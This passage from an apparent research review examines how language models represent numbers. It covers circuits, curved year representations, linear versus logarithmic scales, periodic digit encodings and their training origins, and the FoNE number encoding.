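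To test this circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the rest of the model a starting year ending in 01, while the circuit still received the real one. The model kept 89.5 per cent of its performance. When they swapped the two inputs, the model favoured invalid years.

The vectors that enter these MLPs lie in order of the starting year, but removing the dimensions that show this order changed the results little. Even when the researchers removed all linearly readable information about the year from the attention heads' output, the difference in probability fell only from 81.7 to 64.7 points. The model can therefore do much of the comparison without the ordered arrangement.

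### Is there one direction for "more"?

A model may have a single direction from small to large that it uses for years, metres or people, depending on the question. Heinzerling and Inui tested whether editing one property also shifts others. In Llama 2 7B, the average Spearman correlations were 0.65 for the property they meant to change and 0.53 for the others. In Llama 2 13B, they were 0.85 and 0.58.

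Some side effects make sense. Editing birth years also shifted death years, with a correlation of 0.68, and people born later usually die later. But the averages also include pairs such as birth year and population, which have no obvious link. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model relies mainly on a shared range from small to large, while the larger model combines that range with directions for particular properties.

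The size of the overlap is hard to judge from these figures because rank correlations don't measure how far the answers move. An edit that shifts birth years by a century and populations by 1 per cent could get the same score for both. The overlap would be easier to judge from the angles between the directions and the size of each shift relative to the property's normal range.

The greater-than circuit gives some support for a shared mechanism. GPT-2 also used it to complete price ranges, as in "ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17", where YY stands for two digits. The circuit alone recovered 88.9 per cent of the model's performance on these prompts. But completing a year and completing a price both require two digits larger than the two given, so the model may treat them as the same task without representing price or time. The circuit also became active on prompts where the right year is a smaller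 number, such as those about a war that ended in 17YY or lasted from 7YY BC, and GPT-2 wrongly favoured larger numbers.

Physical sizes are a more demanding test, because the larger number can belong to the smaller object. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. A model with a general size direction could put both lengths on one scale and compare their positions. The correct answer depends on

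log(number 1) − log(number 2) + log(unit 1) − log(unit 2)

In the same unit, the base-10 logarithm of 110 cm minus that of 1.2 m is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. The models were usually right when this difference was far from zero and made many more mistakes when it was close to zero.

Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly a model would prefer one answer. The table shows R² for Qwen3 4B on metric lengths. In the close pairs, the longer length is at most about 1.6 times the shorter one.

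| Prediction based on | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True difference in length | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths on a shared scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

On close pairs, the two simple cues predict the model's preference well, while the shared scale barely predicts it. Similarly, swapping causal subspaces changed the model's answers as predicted more often when the subspaces represented the difference in numbers and the difference in units than when they represented the two complete lengths.

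The subspaces for complete lengths still worked better than chance, so the models may partly convert units too. But the separate cues predict the models' mistakes better than they should if the models used one accurate direction for size in these comparisons. Together with the side effects in Llama 2, this suggests that quantities share some directions, but that models don't use one general scale for all of them.

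### Is the line of years straight?

A probe can find a direction along which years increase even if the years lie on a curve. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) examined the vectors for the written years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits vectors into many separate features, to isolate the part of each vector that represents the year. The years formed a single curve that bends through several dimensions, and their order along the curve had a rank correlation above 0.99 with their calendar order.

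A curve lets later layers compute more functions of the year with linear operations. Let *z* run from 0 for 1900 to 1 for 2000. If the vector contains only *z*, any linear combination of its coordinates rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same. If it contains both *z* and *z*², the combination *z* − *z*² peaks at 1950, so a single neuron could respond most strongly to the middle of the century. A linear probe can still recover *z*, so Gurnee and Tegmark's results don't rule out a curve.

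Models represent other quantities along curves too. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a model that counts the characters in a line of text to decide where to break it. The count lies on a rippling curve that many attention heads build together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) attributes the curve of years to regularities in how often words appear together.

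Steering a vector a long way in a straight line can therefore take it off the curve, to a point that doesn't correspond to any year. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving along the curve for temperature changes a model's descriptions smoothly and predictably. Heinzerling and Inui likewise suspect that editing along one straight direction is too simple. If the birth years that models retrieve from names also lie on a curve, that could explain some of the jumps in Popper's birth year, but Modell and colleagues studied only written years. They also found that recent years lie further apart on the curve than earlier ones.

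## Is magnitude stored on a linear or a logarithmic scale?

A direction can order quantities without spacing them evenly, as in GPT-2's curve of years. On a linear scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 110, which have the same difference, while on a logarithmic scale they are as far apart as 100 and 200, which have the same ratio. Researchers have reported both scales for plain numbers in language models, but some used the same term for different measurements.

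### Three kinds of spacing

On a linear scale, the position of a number *n* is proportional to *n*, and on a logarithmic scale it is proportional to log *n*. Power-law scales fall between the two, with position proportional to *n*^β for some β between 0 and 1.

| Scale | Position of *n* | From 10 to 20 | From 100 to 200 | Second distance ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (β = 1) | *n* | 10 | 100 | 10 |
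| Power law with β = 0.5 | √*n* | 1.31 | 4.14 | 3.16 |
| Logarithmic | ln *n* | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |

The last column equals 10^β, so it approaches 1 as β approaches 0. With β = 0.01 it is 1.02, and the scale is hard to distinguish from a logarithmic one in practice.

The scale determines how a model's errors vary with the size of the number. If every position on a linear scale is uncertain by 2 units, the model confuses 10 with 12 and 1,000 with 1,002. On a logarithmic scale, a constant uncertainty is a fixed percentage of the number, so a model that confuses 10 with 12 also confuses 1,000 with 1,200.

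### Weber's law and the case for logarithms

People and animals make errors of the second kind when they judge how many objects they see. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* describes this as Weber's law, in which the smallest noticeable difference is a constant fraction (the Weber fraction) of the quantity. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can just tell 10 dots from 12, or 100 from 120.

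Weber's law can result from either a logarithmic scale with constant noise or a linear scale whose noise grows in proportion to the number. According to *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined*, the two predict similar accuracy, and people's response times are needed to tell them apart. Weber-like errors in a language model are therefore weak evidence for logarithmic spacing.

There is also an argument that a logarithmic scale is the best use of limited resources. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, asked how a brain should share out *N* noisy neurons, with a limit on their total activity, to transmit as much information as possible about a quantity *s*. If *s* occurs with probability p(s), their solution is

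density of neurons at s = N · p(s)

smallest noticeable difference at s ∝ 1/p(s)

Common values get more neurons and finer distinctions. If numbers occur with a probability proportional to 1/*n*, the smallest noticeable difference is proportional to *n*, which is Weber's law. The position of *n* on the scale is the number of neurons assigned to smaller values, and adding up 1/*n* gives ln *n*, so the scale is logarithmic. The ranges 10 to 20 and 100 to 200 get equal numbers of neurons because numbers from each range occur equally often.

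Numbers in text follow this pattern only roughly. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (March 2026), Cacioli counted 6 million mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents. Their frequency fell in proportion to *n*^−0.77, which Cacioli considers close enough to 1/*n* for approximately logarithmic spacing. But if we put 0.77 into Ganguli and Simoncelli's formula, a number's position becomes proportional to *n*^0.23. This scale is strongly compressed, but the distance from 100 to 200 would be 1.7 times the distance from 10 to 20, whereas on a logarithmic scale the two would be equal.

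It is also unclear how far a theory about noisy neurons applies to a language model, which does not need to conserve metabolic energy. The theory still makes a prediction that can be compared with the measurements.

### What "linearly" means in a linear probe

Zhu, Dai and Sui trained their probes to predict the logarithm of each number, log₂(*x*), not *x* itself. They chose the logarithm for numerical stability, because their numbers had between 2 and 10 digits and the largest would have dominated the fit. Their title states that language models encode the value of numbers "linearly", which here means that a linear formula can recover log₂(*x*) from the model's vector, and a small neural network did no better. Other researchers have cited the paper as evidence that models space numbers evenly, which a fit to log₂(*x*) does not show.

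Zhu and colleagues found that some direction in the vector tracks the logarithm of the number. They never tried a linear target, so Cacioli is wrong to present their result as a preference for linear targets that conflicts with other researchers' evidence for logarithms.

The logarithmic target also helps explain why their probes' predictions correlated so well with the true values yet usually missed them by more than 1 per cent. The targets ran from about 3.3 to 33.2, and an error of 1 per cent in the number is only 0.014 on that scale, so a probe's errors can be small relative to the whole range and still exceed 1 per cent of the number.

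In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) also trained probes to predict a number's log₂. Their best probe for Mistral 7B had a median error of 2.3 per cent on artificial questions that mixed plain numerals with scientific notation such as 5.7 × 10², and 19 per cent on numbers in real scientific papers. When they trained a probe on both notations in the artificial questions, a single direction gave the logarithm in both, with an R² above 0.998. Probes trained on one notation transferred poorly to the other, with an R² of 0.56 from plain numerals to scientific notation and 0.34 the other way. Their explanation is that one kind of data isn't enough to determine the direction.

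A probe's design can affect its accuracy more than the choice of scale does, so comparing probes for *n* and log *n* may not show which scale a model uses. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) used probes to predict how Llama 2 would continue a series of numbers. For the mean of the model's predictions, an ordinary neural network had a squared error of 0.0091 with logarithmic scaling and 0.0092 without it. A probe designed to treat a number's magnitude separately reduced the error to 0.0061. The numbers in this test covered a narrow range, where the two scales differ least.

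### How a probe can hide uneven spacing

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, compared a supervised method with an unsupervised one. They gave six models short lists of equations in which each number equals itself, and took the vector at the last equals sign, where the model was about to repeat a number. The numbers came from clusters around powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020.

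They then placed the numbers on a single line using PCA, which does not use the numbers' values, and again using partial least squares, which is fitted to predict them. They measured spacing with an index that estimates the factor by which the step between neighbouring powers of ten grows each time. On a linear scale, the step from 10 to 100 is 90 and the next is 900, so the index is 10. On a logarithmic scale, the steps are equal, so the index is 1.

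| Model | Index with PCA | Index with partial least squares |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |

AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that only PCA reveals systematic compression, but their own index suggests a weaker conclusion. With partial least squares, five of the six models are still well below 10, the value for a linear scale. An index of 2.62, for example, corresponds to a power law with β = 0.42. Only Mistral 7B looks linear, and its value is very unreliable, with a standard deviation of 8.28 across runs.

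The two methods do differ in every model, though, and a small example shows why. Suppose the vectors for 1, 10 and 100 have two coordinates. The first is *u* = log₁₀ *n*, which gives 0, 1 and 2. The second, *v*, is a slight bend with the values 0, 0.01 and 0.04. Nearly all the spread is along *u*, so PCA finds a logarithmic scale. But a probe trained on *n* can use the formula

1 − 31.5u + 4,050v

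which gives exactly 1, 10 and 100. The probe reports perfectly even spacing because it has magnified a tiny bend in the vectors. Real probes usually limit how large such weights can get, which may be why partial least squares landed between the two scales in most models.

Conversely, if numbers lie evenly along a slightly curved line, a probe can use the curvature to recover log *n*. The high scores of Zhu and colleagues and of Yuchi and colleagues therefore don't establish logarithmic spacing, just as a high score for *n* wouldn't establish linear spacing.

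PCA avoids this problem, but the chosen direction held only 31 to 60 per cent of the variance, and the model may not read the number from it. In Llama 3.1 8B the direction barely put the numbers in order, with a rank correlation of 0.41, so that model's index means little.

A more serious difficulty is that number length can look like a logarithmic scale. The numbers 10, 100 and 1,000 have two, three and four digits, so a model that recorded only the number of digits would place powers of ten at equal steps, as a logarithm does. AlQuabeh and colleagues checked for this with random letter strings of matching lengths. In Pythia 2.8B, the letter strings also fell in order of length, with a rank correlation of 0.89 and an index of 0.53, almost the same as for numbers. Mistral 7B gave a similar result. Numbers had about twice as much of their variance along the line as letters did, so length is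 unlikely to be the full explanation, but it could account for much of the apparent logarithmic scale in those two models. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, Zhu and colleagues' probe gave similar predictions for all numbers of the same length, and it distinguished between them only in deeper layers.

### Measuring the distances between vectors

A third method compares distances between vectors, so it doesn't require choosing a direction. Cacioli put 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into sentences such as "The number 50 is a quantity" and averaged each number's vectors over five sentences. Cacioli then measured the distance between the two vectors in each of the 325 pairs of numbers, and checked whether those distances came in the same order as the differences in *n* or the differences in log *n*.

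In the later half of Llama 3 8B's layers, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for logarithmic distances and 0.51 to 0.69 for linear ones. Fits to the distances themselves had an R² of 0.83 to 0.88 for the logarithmic scale at the best layers and 0.14 to 0.32 for the linear one. The logarithmic scale also fitted better at all 16 layers in the later half of Mistral 7B and at the 14 layers tested in Qwen 2.5 7B, although Qwen's correlations reached only about 0.79.

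Digit count can't explain most of this, since it accounts for far less of the variation in distances than logarithmic size does. Llama 3 also represents nearly every number in the set with a single token, which removes the problem of longer numbers having more tokens.

Cacioli fitted a power law and estimated β at about 0.01 in all three models, which is far more compression than the 0.23 that efficient coding predicts from the frequency of numbers in text. Because the estimate is the same in three different models, the fitting procedure may have reached its lower limit, so it is safer to read the value as a sign of very strong compression than as a measurement. Either way, the result doesn't closely match the prediction. Cacioli also did not train a model on text with a different distribution of numbers, which would test whether frequency is the cause.

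#### Frequency and the choice of numbers

Frequency could also matter in a simpler way. If a number's frequency is proportional to *n*^−0.77, then

log(frequency) = constant − 0.77 · log n

A model that arranged numbers only by how common they are would appear to have a logarithmic scale of size. As a control, Cacioli matched the 26 numbers with 26 nouns of similar frequency. The distances between the nouns followed their meanings and hardly reflected their frequency, which makes it less likely that frequency alone orders the numbers. A more direct test would check whether numbers that are unusually common for their size, such as 365 or 911, sit near numbers of similar size or near smaller numbers that are equally common.

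The 26 numbers are also an unusual sample. They include every integer from 1 to 10 but only seven numbers from 100 upwards, all round. Sixteen of the 26 are multiples of 10, which all fall on the same point of a circle with period 2, 5 or 10. These circles increase the distance between 1 and 2 but not between 200 and 300. A perfectly linear scale combined with a few such circles would therefore look compressed on this sample. It is unknown how much of the result this explains.

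Like Cacioli's evidence, the similarity ratings that Marjieh and colleagues collected for all integers from 0 to 999 suggest a logarithmic scale, although these are ratings rather than vectors. Ratio-based distance and string distance together explained 73 per cent of the variation in the ratings. When the researchers replaced the ratio-based distance with the plain difference, this fell to 57 per cent.

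GPT-J is the clearest counterexample to a logarithmic scale. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that its first principal component rises almost linearly from 0 to 99, whereas a logarithm would curve visibly over this range. PCA isn't fitted to target values, so the linear spacing can't be a result of fitting to a linear target. However, they analyzed the output of the first layer, while Cacioli's comparison covers the second half of the network, and the two studies have no models in common.

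### Does the logarithmic arrangement affect comparisons?

If models compare quantities by position on a logarithmic scale, their accuracy should depend on the ratio between the quantities. Cacioli tested this with questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. Llama's accuracy rose from 75 per cent when the larger number was 5 per cent greater to 89 per cent when it was three times as large. This gives a Weber fraction of 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36.

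Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the numbers than on their ratio, even though its vectors are arranged logarithmically too. It also scored 50 per cent when asked to choose between two ordinary numerals, because it favoured one answer position. Its results may therefore reflect trouble with the multiple-choice format more than its number scale.

Cacioli repeated the distance measurements with 19 durations, from one second to one year, and 14 lengths, from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. Logarithmic distances again fit better than linear ones at every layer tested in both models. But when asked which of two durations or lengths was greater, the models scored between 47 and 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

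Cacioli takes this as a sign that an orderly arrangement doesn't guarantee the ability to use it. That conclusion is less secure because the models might have failed at converting units rather than at comparing sizes. The vectors for equal quantities in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less alike than those for different quantities in the same unit. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test in a single unit if this happened, but did not. The units may also have produced the logarithmic pattern, since a model that only put seconds, minutes, hours and days in order would place short and long durations roughly where a logarithmic scale does.

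#### Pushing vectors along the scale

Cacioli also moved Llama's vectors along a direction taken from a probe trained on log *n*, which changed the probability of Llama's answers to the number comparisons. To check that the choice of direction mattered, Cacioli compared this effect with that of moving the vectors along random directions.

| Model | Effect relative to random directions, earlier layer | Effect where the logarithmic pattern is clearest |
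|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.1 times (layer 5) | 1.2 times (layer 23) |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 times (layer 13) | 2.3 times (layer 22) |

In Llama, the intervention worked best where the logarithmic pattern was weaker and barely worked where the pattern was strongest. Even at layer 5, it moved the probability by only 2.8 percentage points on average. The contrast in Mistral was small.

One possible reason is that the clear arrangement of numbers in a late layer may be left over from a stage that the comparison has already passed. Zhu and colleagues found that replacing vectors at the number tokens in Mistral 7B had a large effect before layer 14 but almost none after layer 20, by which time the last token held what the model needed. The late-layer result could also come from pushing along the wrong direction. With 4,096 coordinates and 26 numbers, the probe fitted perfectly at every layer,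 so many different directions would have fitted equally well. Cacioli did confirm that the main direction of spread correlated with log *n* at above 0.8, but this does not rule out the problem.

### A scale centred on the present

The spacing can also depend on what a number stands for. Li, Yao and colleagues (*The Other Mind*, 2025) asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, then repeated the task with the same numerals described as plain numbers.

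For plain numbers, logarithmic distance predicted most models' ratings best. This is little evidence for or against linear spacing, because Li and colleagues didn't test a linear distance, and the two scales are nearly the same between 1525 and 2524. The ratings for years are more informative. In most models, the best predictor was a logarithmic scale that starts at 2025 and runs in both directions. On this scale, 1975 and 2015 are far apart because they are 50 and 10 years before 2025, a ratio of 5. The years 1535 and 1575 are also 40 years apart, but they are much closer on this scale because they are 490 and 450 years before 2025, a ratio of 1.09.

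Li and colleagues fixed the centre of the scale at 2025 in advance. They also searched for the region where neighbouring years seemed least alike, and five models had a fairly clear one between 2010 and 2024. The larger models also had neurons whose activity followed the logarithm of the distance from 2025. In one layer of Qwen 2.5 72B, this logarithm explained 76 per cent of the variation in these neurons' average activity for past years. An ordinary logarithm of the year can't produce this pattern, because it compresses later years more than earlier ones.

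### How a logarithm and waves can share one vector

Cacioli planned to test for periodic structure only if the linear, logarithmic and power-law fits were all poor, with an R² below 0.20 at most layers. This never happened, so Cacioli did not run the test. Cacioli reads this as a lack of evidence for periodic encoding beyond what the three scales explain. But a good logarithmic fit doesn't rule out circles. At Llama's best layers, it left 12 to 17 per cent of the variation in distances unexplained, and the many multiples of 10 in the sample would have hidden most of any contribution from short-period circles.

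Other researchers have found those circles in the same model. Levy and Geva's probes read decimal digits from the hidden states of Llama 3 8B, and Fu and colleagues' probes read the last digit from its embeddings without error. The simplest way to fit all this together is to take the generalised helix and replace its linear term with a logarithm. If the directions are at right angles, the distance between the vectors for *m* and *n* is then

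distance² = k² · (ln m − ln n)² + Σ 4r_T² · sin²(π(m − n)/T), summed over the periods T

where *k* sets the length of the logarithmic line and r_T is the radius of each circle. For 200 and 300, every circle with a period of 2, 5, 10 or 100 contributes zero, so the distance depends only on the logarithm. For 937 and 938, the logarithmic term is tiny, at 0.001*k*, and the circles supply almost all the distance.

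Different methods would detect different parts of this formula. PCA on numbers that span several powers of ten would find the logarithm if *k* is large enough. A Fourier transform would show peaks at short periods, which would come from the circles because a logarithm changes too smoothly to produce them. Both encodings would be useful, since a logarithmic reading accurate to 2 per cent places 937 only to within about 19, and the circles can narrow that down to the exact number.

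This combined formula is a hypothesis. Fitting it to every integer from 1 to 999, with a free power β in place of the logarithm, would test it. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a related structure in the character count it uses to break lines of text. The counts from 1 to 150 lie on a curve that needs six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of its variance. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* reports that a linear probe still reads this count with an R² of 0.985, so a high R² does not show that the values lie on a straight, evenly spaced line.

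Ten features divide this curve into overlapping ranges, and the ranges widen as the count increases, as they would on a compressed scale. The researchers argue that the model needs several dimensions because keeping 150 positions distinguishable on a single line would require either very long vectors for the high counts or very small gaps between neighbours. The normalisation steps in a transformer remove most of the benefit of longer vectors. Bending the line through a few more dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors stay about equally long. Fitting so many positions into so few dimensions also produces ripples in the curve. As a result, vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, but as the distance between counts grows, their vectors first point in partly opposite directions and then become similar again.

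## Where do the periodic encodings come from, and does building them in help?

How often each number appears in the training text can alone give a model spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, but it isn't enough to let a linear probe read remainders from the model. To find out what makes remainders readable, Fu and colleagues trained copies of their 300-million-parameter Transformer on altered versions of the same 10 billion tokens of web text.

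### Altering the training text

In the most extreme version, they replaced every number token with a random one, sampled so that each number kept its overall frequency. For example, "the 50 American states" might become "the 3 American states" or "the 200 American states". The spectrum barely changed, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance.

A milder version kept each document's words but replaced its numbers with a run of numbers from other documents. This preserved sequences such as 1, 2, 3 but removed their connection to the surrounding words. Other versions left the text intact but limited how much of it the model could process at once, either by cutting it into short windows or by restricting how many numbers could appear together.

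| Training condition | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2% |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0% |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8% |
| Numbers resampled at random | chance |

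The words around a number therefore matter a great deal. When the model had access to only one number at a time, and so couldn't compare numbers, the probe still identified the last digit correctly about half the time. Fu and colleagues conclude that the surrounding text and the other numbers in it both contribute.

The size of each contribution is harder to determine. The researchers kept numbers apart by cutting the text halfway between them, which also left the model with less text around each number. Some of the fall from 85.4 to 45.0 per cent could therefore come from the missing text. Short windows reduce the surrounding text but also keep numbers apart, so their effect may not come from the missing text alone.

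With windows of two tokens, the model sees only the token just before a number, which still helps more than a full page of mismatched text. The experiments don't identify which words help. Plausible candidates are contexts that favour certain endings, such as prices ending in 99 or clock times ending in 30.

The researchers trained two of the copies further on six-digit and nine-digit addition. The copy trained on unaltered text, which had separable remainders, learned much faster than the one trained on text with randomly resampled numbers, which lacked them. But the second copy had never seen numbers used sensibly, so its slower learning may have had other causes.

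### Architecture and optimiser

Training on the same text can produce quite different results depending on the network and the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. Fu and colleagues compared AdamW, the usual choice, with Muon, a newer optimiser. The table shows kappa for the last digit.

| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
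| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |

Neither optimiser is better for all three, and the spectra look nearly the same in every case. The LSTM stayed at chance with both 4 and 12 layers, so depth did not cause its failure. Adding residual connections raised its kappa to 85 per cent on parity but helped much less on the last digit.

In the Transformer, the spikes and the separable remainders grew smoothly from the start of training. Small networks trained on modular addition, by contrast, often memorise their examples first and develop circles much later, when they suddenly begin to solve new problems.

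### Learning from addition alone

Models can also acquire separable remainders by training only on long sums whose numbers are split into three-digit tokens. Fu and colleagues got this result with both optimisers. Models trained on short sums, in which every number is a single token, had a spectrum that varied from run to run and no separable remainders. A probe that places last digits on a circle was 84 per cent accurate on new numbers in a model trained on the long sums, and 11 per cent in one trained on the short sums.

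The explanation lies in what the model has to write. Take 347,231,905 + 120,890,400 = 468,122,305. The last groups add up to 1,305, but the model has to write 305 and carry the 1. Each group of the answer follows the rule

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1,000

so 905 and 400 must lead to the same token as 5 and 300. A circle with 1,000 positions handles this wrapping automatically, and so does any shorter circle whose period divides 1,000, including those with periods 2, 5 and 10. These models also use one table both to read numbers and to score possible answers, so the pressure to wrap acts directly on the number embeddings.

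Sums below 1,000 never wrap around modulo 1,000, so the task doesn't favour periods that divide 1,000. For example, 347 + 231 = 578 is correct modulo 1,000, modulo 1,111 or with no modulus.

The two tasks also differ in size. Single-token numbers allow only about 500,000 sums, and the model trained on each roughly 1,000 times. The researchers therefore compared two tokenisers on the same task, six-digit addition. Three-digit tokens produced the usual periods and separable remainders, while six-digit tokens produced neither. Tokenisation is therefore the likely cause, but the comparison isn't quite conclusive, because a six-digit tokeniser needs up to a million number vectors, and each appears in far fewer sums.

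#### Why base 15 works and base 16 doesn't

If the periods come from the way people write numbers, a different base should change them. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit sums in three bases:

| Base | Remainders the probe could read |
|---|---|
| 10 | mod 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | mod 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | none |

They explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. If *p* and *q* have no common factor, a number's remainders mod *p* and mod *q* together determine its remainder mod *pq*. A model can therefore split the problem of finding a last digit with 15 possible values into a problem mod 3 and a problem mod 5.

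For example, suppose the last digits are 11 and 7 in base 15. Their remainders mod 3 are 2 and 1, which add up to 0 mod 3. Their remainders mod 5 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3 mod 5. The digit 3 is the only one of the 15 digits with remainder 0 mod 3 and remainder 3 mod 5. This is correct, because 11 + 7 = 18 = 15 + 3.

Base 10 splits into 2 and 5 in the same way. Base 16 can't, because its only prime factor is 2. A digit's remainder mod 8 already determines its remainder mod 2, and 3 and 11 have the same remainders in both cases. In the base-16 model, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies.

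The theorem explains which splits are available, but not why a model that can't split the problem should learn no useful circle. Nanda and colleagues' network learned five circles for addition modulo 113, which can't be split either because 113 is prime, so something else about the base-16 task probably matters too. The experiment covers only sums, so it doesn't test what a model would learn from ordinary text written in another base.

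### What months and years suggest about numbers

Ordinary text contains far more dates, prices and quantities than addition problems, so the need to wrap at 1,000 is unlikely to explain much of what models learn from it. Karkada and colleagues instead propose that the shape formed by a set of word vectors follows from how often the words occur near one another, and they derive this shape for the words for months and years.

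Let P_i be the frequency of word *i*, and P_ij the probability of finding words *i* and *j* close together. The theory starts from a table with the entries

M(i, j) = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

which are positive for words that occur together more often than chance. Simple word-embedding methods such as word2vec, which learn only from pairs of nearby words, approximately reproduce the strongest patterns in this table (its leading eigenvectors).

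The key assumption is symmetry. For months, it means that M depends only on the gap between them, so January and March have the same entry as June and August. The strongest patterns in such a table are always sines and cosines. A month at angle θ on the calendar therefore gets the vector

[a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …]

The sizes a₁, a₂ and so on depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls as the gap grows. In Wikipedia it falls roughly exponentially, so the faster waves are smaller. The once-a-year wave is the largest, and a plot of the two strongest directions shows a circle.

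Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve, with the faster waves visible as ripples. Both predictions match the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B and word embeddings that Karkada and colleagues trained on Wikipedia. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years that the symmetry no longer quite holds.

When researchers erased all information about which months occur together, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle in the right order. This works because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" tends to occur near "December" and "beach" near "August", which is enough to place the two months apart. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the 12 months was enough to recover the order. This fits the finding that a Transformer learns a good deal about last digits even when it never sees two numbers together.

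#### How far this reaches numerals

Karkada and colleagues mention number lines as another open sequence, but their experiments cover only months, years and American states. If co-occurrence falls as smoothly for numbers as they found it does for years, the theory would put numbers on a smooth curve dominated by long waves, with no special role for periods 2, 5 and 10.

Gemma reads numbers one digit at a time, and in their results its vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are unusually similar. A smooth fall can't produce this pattern, which the researchers attribute to the tokeniser.

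The general form of the theory allows co-occurrence to depend in any way on the gap between two numbers. If numbers that differ by a multiple of 10 appeared together unusually often, the theory would predict a wave with period 10. But co-occurrence probably also depends on the numbers themselves, which breaks the symmetry the theory assumes. A writer who mentions 30 may well mention 40 next, but one who mentions 33 has no similar reason to mention 43.

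Fu and colleagues trained word2vec on the same 10 billion tokens and got a kappa of 29.3 per cent for the last digit. A method that works directly from the table of word pairs got 27.1 per cent. Pair counts therefore contain some information about remainders, but a Transformer learns much more from the same text, even when its context contains only one number at a time.

### Transplanting number embeddings

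If pretraining gives models useful number embeddings, a model that learns addition without them should do worse. Zhou and colleagues tested this with the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters). When trained from scratch on their addition questions, it answered 53.95 per cent of new ones correctly. They then copied in the embeddings from a pretrained model, kept them fixed and started the other weights at random. Accuracy rose to 100 per cent with each of five random starts, and the model learned much faster.

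The larger GPT-2-XL reached 94.44 per cent accuracy when trained from scratch, compared with 99.74 per cent after pretraining. Without pretraining, it had no peaks at short periods in its embeddings or its layers' outputs, and its answers were often off by one. Such errors would be expected from a model that can estimate the size of a sum but not its remainders.

The transplant is good evidence that pretrained number embeddings help with addition. It is weaker evidence that their periodic components are responsible, because the embeddings also encode magnitude and much else. Removing the periodic components before the transplant would test this directly.

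Repairing existing embeddings has helped less. When Kadlčík and colleagues corrected four irregular embeddings, errors on sums with those numbers fell by about a quarter.

### FoNE: building the waves in

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, designed a number encoding that consists only of waves. Every number becomes one token, whatever its length, with a circle for each digit. The periods are powers of ten, so 347 has the following angles:

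| Period | Remainder | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 252° |
| 100 | 47 | 169.2° |
| 1,000 | 347 | 124.9° |

Decimals use shorter periods, such as 1 and 0.1. Each circle takes up two coordinates of the embedding, and the remaining coordinates are zero. The method adds the result to the vector of a token that marks where a number goes.

To write a number, the model produces one vector. For each digit, the decoder takes two coordinates of that vector and finds the best match among ten points evenly spaced on a circle, representing the digits 0 to 9. FoNE therefore uses smooth waves for the input and a separate circle for each digit of the output, and the network has to learn to convert one to the other.

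Zhou and colleagues trained models with the Llama 3.2 architecture from scratch on arithmetic, using FoNE and three alternatives. One alternative, xVal, represents a number by scaling a single fixed vector in proportion to the number's value.

| Task | FoNE | One token per digit | Llama 3 tokens | xVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit decimal addition | 100% | 99.85% | 97.94% | 0.44% |
| Five-digit subtraction | 100% | 99.71% | 91.66% | 3.41% |
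| Four-digit multiplication | 98.56% | 81.21% | 8.05% | 0% |

FoNE's main advantage on addition is that it needs less data. It reached 99 per cent accuracy with 6,400 examples, while the models with ordinary tokens needed 409,600, or 64 times as many. Training was also faster, because each number uses only one position. One pass through the addition data took 3 minutes 18 seconds, compared with 11 minutes 48 seconds for the model that used one token per digit.

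#### Which part of the design matters?

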